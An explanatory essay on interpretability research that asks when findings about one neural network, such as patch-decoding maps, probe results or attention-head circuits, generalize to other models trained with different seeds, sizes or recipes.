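The two ViT-B/16 models have the same architecture and almost the same accuracy, but their maps are opposites. Only one was trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), but the comparison doesn't prove that SAM caused the reversal, because these are public pretrained models whose training may also differ in other ways, such as data augmentation. The smaller DeiT shows that model size can matter too.

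All the models that learn to match images with captions, such as CLIP, were inverted. Larger activations in object patches do not explain why the classifiers were inverted. When Schaffer and colleagues measured only the direction of the activations, not their size, the SAM model's figure rose only from 6.4 to 8.4 per cent.

### How the data and the seed change the map

To control the causes, Schaffer and colleagues trained small vision transformers on artificial images. Each image contained a small square of random values, the "object", surrounded by random noise. They varied the *object to background-noise ratio*, defined as

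OBNR = √( [Tr Cov(x) / dim(x)] / [Tr Cov(n) / dim(n)] )

where x is the list of the object's pixel values and n is the list of the background's. Tr Cov is the sum of the variances of these values, and dim is the number of values. The ratio therefore compares how much a typical object pixel varies with how much a typical background pixel varies. If the average variance is 4 in the object and 1 in the background, the ratio is 2. The object is hardest to distinguish from the background when the ratio is near 1.

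The researchers trained 198 classifiers and 232 models that matched each image with a list of numbers standing in for a caption.

| Ratio | Classifiers | Image–caption models |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 1 | Aligned | Inverted |
| Near 1 | No reliable pattern | Aligned |
| Well above 1 | Inverted | Inverted |

Some models didn't follow these tendencies. In one image-caption setup, three runs that differed only in random seed produced one aligned model, one inverted model and one with no reliable pattern. Models trained on the same task performed about equally well, so their performance didn't predict which kind of map they would produce.

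Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a simple transformer can classify its inputs as well as possible and still produce any of the three kinds of map. Suppose the elephant patches store a value of 2, and the next layer multiplies it by 3 before passing it to the class token, which receives 6. If the patches store −2 and the layer multiplies by −3, the class token still receives 6, but patch decoding now gives the elephant a negative score. The patches could also store 0.002 and the layer multiply by 3,000, leaving almost nothing visible on the map. The loss depends only on the output, so it is the same for all three versions.

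The patches behind an inverted map may hold the same information with the opposite sign, and a linear probe trained on them could still find it. Patch decoding fails because it assumes that patch tokens and the class token represent a class in the same way. An inverted map therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned different features or ignores the object.

The proof doesn't explain why a particular real model produces one kind of map. It also can't yet predict how a model such as CLIP will behave, because the artificial images are far simpler than photographs and Schaffer and colleagues didn't measure the ratio for real datasets. Researchers can test a model on images with marked object outlines before relying on its maps. A single test for the whole model may not be enough, because in the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-L/14, the maps were inverted for animals and showed no reliable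 pattern for other objects.

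## When does a finding about one model hold for another?

A finding about one model may not hold for another, even if their test scores match. For example, patch decoding can give opposite maps for two vision transformers with almost the same accuracy. Matching outputs on every input would be much stronger evidence, but the mathematical results that let us conclude from this that two networks share their features hold only under strict conditions.

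### Why the loss doesn't settle the representation

Divide a classifier into a part h, which turns an input x into a representation, and a part c, which turns the representation into an answer. The loss depends only on the answer, c(h(x)). Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives a simple way to change the representation without changing any answer. Add some extra information q(x) to the representation and let the output part ignore it:

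h′(x) = (h(x), q(x))

c′(u, v) = c(u)

Suppose h records only an animal's shape, and q is 1 if the animal stands on grass and 0 if it stands on sand. Both versions of the classifier have the same loss, but a probe can recover the background perfectly from h′, while from h it can only predict the background from the shape.

Sevetlidis's general rule is that a network's outputs determine a property of its representation only if every permitted combination of h and c that produces those outputs has that property. An architecture with no spare dimensions permits fewer combinations. Training may also make some combinations more likely than others. Weight decay, for instance, tends to shrink the weights behind a feature that the output never uses. The construction therefore proves that such pairs of networks can exist, but it doesn't prove that they are common.

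Sevetlidis trained ResNet-18s to tell water birds from land birds in photographs with water or land backgrounds, using five training methods with ten seeds each. Sevetlidis chose settings to match ordinary training in validation accuracy and loss. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions along which a representation varies.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Background read by a probe (%) | Effective rank |
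|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| Bottleneck | 88.3 | 82.1 | 1.9 |
| Variational bottleneck, which adds noise | 88.8 | 85.5 | 1.8 |
| Penalty on changes under augmentation | 89.0 | 89.3 | 20.8 |
| Supervised contrastive loss | 88.8 | 89.3 | 18.7 |

Both bottlenecks clearly changed the representation. The lower ranks in the last two rows are less convincing evidence of a change, because the rank of the ordinary networks had a standard deviation of 18.9 across seeds. All four methods also act directly on the representation, whereas dropout and label smoothing do so only partly or not at all.

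### When matching outputs are enough

A stronger guarantee exists for networks that apply a softmax to logits of the form h(x) · w_y, where h(x) is now the last hidden layer and w_y contains the output weights for label y. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that if two such networks have equally wide last hidden layers and give identical probabilities for every input, those layers are invertible linear transformations of each other. Any feature that a linear probe can read from one layer can therefore also be read from the other, although individual neurons, distances and CKA can differ.

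The guarantee requires a *diversity condition* that the activations and the differences between output weights both extend along every dimension of the layer. This rules out Sevetlidis's extra coordinate, which has no output weights. The condition also requires more labels than dimensions. GPT-2 can meet it because its labels are about 50,000 tokens and it has far fewer dimensions, but a ResNet-18 with 200 classes and 512 neurons in its last hidden layer can't.

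Real networks never match exactly, and near matches are much less informative. For example, a last hidden layer with two neurons could place four classes a quarter-turn apart around a circle, in the order car, truck, ship, horse, with the output weights for each class pointing toward its photographs. Another network could use the order car, truck, horse, ship. No linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other, because cars and ships are opposite each other in the first network and at right angles in the second.

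If the output weights have length 3, the KL divergence between the two networks is about 0.13. At length 10, the representations are the same but the divergence is only about 0.0005, because differences among unlikely labels hardly affect it. Nielsen and colleagues proved that lengthening the weights can make the divergence arbitrarily small while the representations stay far from linearly related.

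Similar swaps appeared in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in another. But the KL divergence between those runs was about 1.1, so their outputs weren't nearly identical. The last hidden layer also had only two neurons, which left little room for each class to be close to several others.

### Which kind of closeness carries over

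Closeness does carry over if the measure takes unlikely labels seriously. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the average squared distance between two networks' logits, d², after subtracting each network's average logit. They prove that

average canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (m · μ)

where m is the number of dimensions and μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. The correlation is 1 if the two layers are linear transformations of each other. With m = 10, μ = 0.5 and d² = 1, it must be at least 0.8. If μ is tiny, the guarantee disappears, so features that barely affect the logits remain the hardest to vouch for.

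A small KL divergence also limits d², which can be at most the KL divergence times 4(log τ)²/τ, where τ is the lowest probability that either network gives any label. If τ is one in a million and the KL divergence is 0.001, this bound is about 760,000, which is too loose to be useful.

This difference had a large effect on distillation. The teachers learned to recognize 33 kinds of bird and also attributes such as crest colour, and a linear probe could recover the attributes from their last layer with 92 per cent accuracy. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities through KL divergence classified 93 per cent of the birds correctly, but a probe recovered the attributes from them with only 6 per cent accuracy, compared with 3 per cent for guessing. Students that matched the logits classified 92 per cent of the birds correctly, and a probe recovered the attributes with 72 to 75 per cent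 accuracy. Each average covers five teachers with five students each, so an unlucky seed can't explain the gap.

A researcher who found crest colour in the teacher's last layer would therefore be wrong to expect it in the same layer of an equally accurate student. The attributes may still be readable from an earlier layer or with a nonlinear probe. The KL loss here had no temperature, and a high temperature would have made it more like logit matching. The theory covers only the last hidden layer and the output weights, and it is an open problem whether similar guarantees exist for middle layers.

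### Five ways for components to correspond

Findings about attention heads are also hard to apply to another model, because a head's index within its layer is as arbitrary as the order of the neurons. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which components of two models can correspond.

| Axis | What the components share | Example |
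|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Both models have a head that attends to the previous token |
| Positional | Absolute or relative location | The head is in layer 3 of both models, or halfway through both |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | The head appears after about 2 billion tokens in both |
| Relational | Connections to other components | In both models, an induction head relies on a previous-token head |
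| Configurational | A region of weight or activation space | The head's weights lie in the same region in both |

Trott considers a shared function the minimum for calling two components the same. He sees induction heads as the most promising candidates for components that generalize, since earlier studies found that across models they perform the same function, emerge at similar points in training, relate similarly to other components and occupy similar relative positions. He suggests that they recur because tracking earlier sequences of tokens directly helps a model predict the next one. The weaker copying in distilled language models suggests that the training recipe can still affect them.

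To try out the framework, Trott measured attention to the previous token in nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Heads with this pattern consistently appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, but the layer they appeared in varied. The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These figures are less impressive than they look because any two curves that rise once and level off are highly correlated.

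Most models come without spare seeds or saved stages of training, so researchers can't check most findings this way. Trott acknowledges this and adds that the available models aren't a representative sample of possible models, since developers built them for particular research or commercial purposes. But he argues that a problem can matter even if it is hard to study. Researchers can use families such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and a study of position or relations doesn't need saved stages of training. He also calls for more open models trained under controlled conditions. This plan is reasonable, but it doesn't fully help someone who studies a single commercial model, because applying results from Pythia to that model is itself a generalization.

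Trott argues that even if automated tools could find the circuits in every new model, researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the results agree or differ. Such tools might remove the need to generalize from one model to another, but only if they worked on each new model, and their performance varies with training.

### Heads for ambiguous words in nine seeds

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) applied these ideas to ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They looked for attention heads that attend from "lamb" to the word before it. They also tested whether a model's representations of "lamb" in two sentences were further apart when people rated the meanings as less related.

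In all nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia, performance on this test rose sharply at similar points in training. The largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most strongly to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Final performance also varied. The timing therefore generalized across seeds, but the head's layer did not.

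Rivière and Trott ran their more demanding tests only on the main versions of the 14-million and 410-million-parameter models, so it is unknown whether the heads had the same function in every seed. Those tests show why attention patterns aren't enough to establish a head's function. In the smaller model, two heads in layer 3 seemed to specialize in attending to the disambiguating word. When the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb", one of them still attended to "friendly", but the other attended mainly to "of", so it was closer to a general previous-token head. When a verb disambiguated the meaning, mostly different heads attended to it.

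Rivière and Trott also disabled the weights that direct these two heads' attention, separately and together. On average, layer 3 kept about 21 percentage points less of its original performance than when they disabled the same weights in other heads in that layer. In the larger model, several heads were more robust to reworded sentences, but disabling six of them had a far smaller effect, with no detectable effect in the best-performing layer. This may be because other heads served the same function. Even in models trained on the same data, a head's importance can change with model size.

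### Circuits that recur across model sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that findings about one model can hold for another, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They traced circuits through training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on four tasks that included indirect object identification and choosing a later year. For each model and stage of training, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

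Similar types of heads appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion. Later in training, individual heads sometimes stopped performing their function and other heads replaced them, but the overall algorithm for identifying the indirect object stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar in small and large models, although larger models used more components.

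If an algorithm persists through a 40-fold change in model size and the replacement of its components, a little dropout seems unlikely to remove it. Greater size may even make models more alike. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks on artificial tasks with 20 seeds per setting and found that wider networks learned more similar representations, which fits the hypothesis that capable models converge.

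The Pythia models share their training data and most of their training recipe, so Tigges and colleagues tested the effects of model size and training time, not the effects of adding a teacher model or changing the loss. They also chose simple tasks whose circuits had already been described in other models, and looked for the types of heads named in that earlier work. This makes a familiar algorithm easier to find than an unfamiliar one.

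The same type of attention head can have opposite effects in different model families. Copy suppression heads reduce the probability of words that have already appeared. In GPT-2 they suppress the correct name, but Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong one. A researcher who had studied only GPT-2 would wrongly expect that removing these heads from Pythia would help it predict the correct name.

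*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found larger differences between architectures with about 1 billion parameters. Induction and previous-token heads again formed at similar times, within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training, but the circuits for multi-step tasks differed. The paper suggests that broad regularities may hold for a class of models even if specific circuits don't. It compares circuits only in the final version of each model and has no baseline for how much circuits vary between seeds.

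Circuits can also fail to generalize within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether circuits found on one version of a task worked on another. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other version's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. The overlap between the two circuits was a poor predictor of whether both would work, since the median was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one. So if a circuit from one model fails in another, the cause may be a difference in the prompts rather than in the training.

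### What different claims assume

How far a finding is likely to generalize depends on how much it claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works on the tested prompts, but there may be other mechanisms behind refusal, and the intervention may fail on new prompts designed to get around it.

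In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The figure depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. This ambiguity matters for generalization because the weaker reading of a claim can hold under a new training recipe even when the stronger reading fails.

| Claim | What it assumes | Evidence needed for a new recipe |
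|---|---|---|
| A feature is decodable | The information is present somewhere in a form the probe can read | New probes on several runs, with untrained networks as a control |
| It is in layer 6 | It is also in the same place in every run | Probes on every layer of several runs |
| Head 4 in layer 6 computes it | The model also depends on that head to produce the feature | A search for heads with the same function, followed by ablation and comparison with other heads |
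| A tool detects it | The feature has the form that the tool expects | Tests on models where other evidence shows whether the feature is present |

Each of the first three claims assumes more than the one before it. Tool detection doesn't fit neatly into that order, because a tool can miss a feature that is still present or detect one that has moved to another head. The claim about head 4 is the least likely to hold literally, even in the same model trained with a new seed. A more useful version would be "a head in the middle layers does this job, and removing it harms performance".

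### A fair test of a new recipe

To test whether such a head, once found in a plain language model, also exists in distilled ones, a researcher would need several runs of each training method with the same architecture, data and training length. The plain models would also need to match the student in size and in any weights copied from the teacher, which they did not in the DistilGPT-2 comparisons.

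The number of runs limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose the researcher compares similarity within recipes with similarity between them. If the teacher had no effect, the true grouping of the runs would be no more likely than any other equal split to show the largest gap. Six runs, three of each recipe, can be split equally in only 10 ways, so even the clearest possible result would occur by chance 10 per cent of the time. With four runs of each, this falls to about 3 per cent, and with five, to under 1 per cent. Five runs of each recipe also provide 25 pairs of runs from different recipes, but these pairs aren't independent, because each run appears in five of them.

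The models should also match in accuracy, since a weaker model may lack a feature only because it has learned less. Sevetlidis matched both accuracy and loss by choosing among training settings. Stopping the better model early is easier, but then the models differ in training length. Comparing them both at equal accuracy and at equal training length would show whether the conclusion depends on which one is matched.

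No single similarity score is enough to decide whether a finding about one model holds for another. If CKA, canonical correlation and a nearest-neighbour measure disagree, the disagreement may suggest what changed, such as a feature's scale rather than its presence. A probe for the specific feature is still necessary, because all three scores can miss a rare feature.

The causal check comes last. The researcher should define in advance what kind of attention head to look for, search every layer of every run for it, and compare the effect of ablating it with the effect of ablating other heads in the same layer. Repeating the test with reworded prompts would show whether the result depends on the wording.

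If the head is in layer 3 in half the runs of each recipe and in layer 4 in the rest, the evidence doesn't suggest that distillation moved it. If plain and distilled runs all have such a head but ablating it harms only the plain ones, the attention pattern carried over but its importance didn't. The researcher should then test whether other heads in the distilled models can do the same job before concluding that those models don't use the feature.
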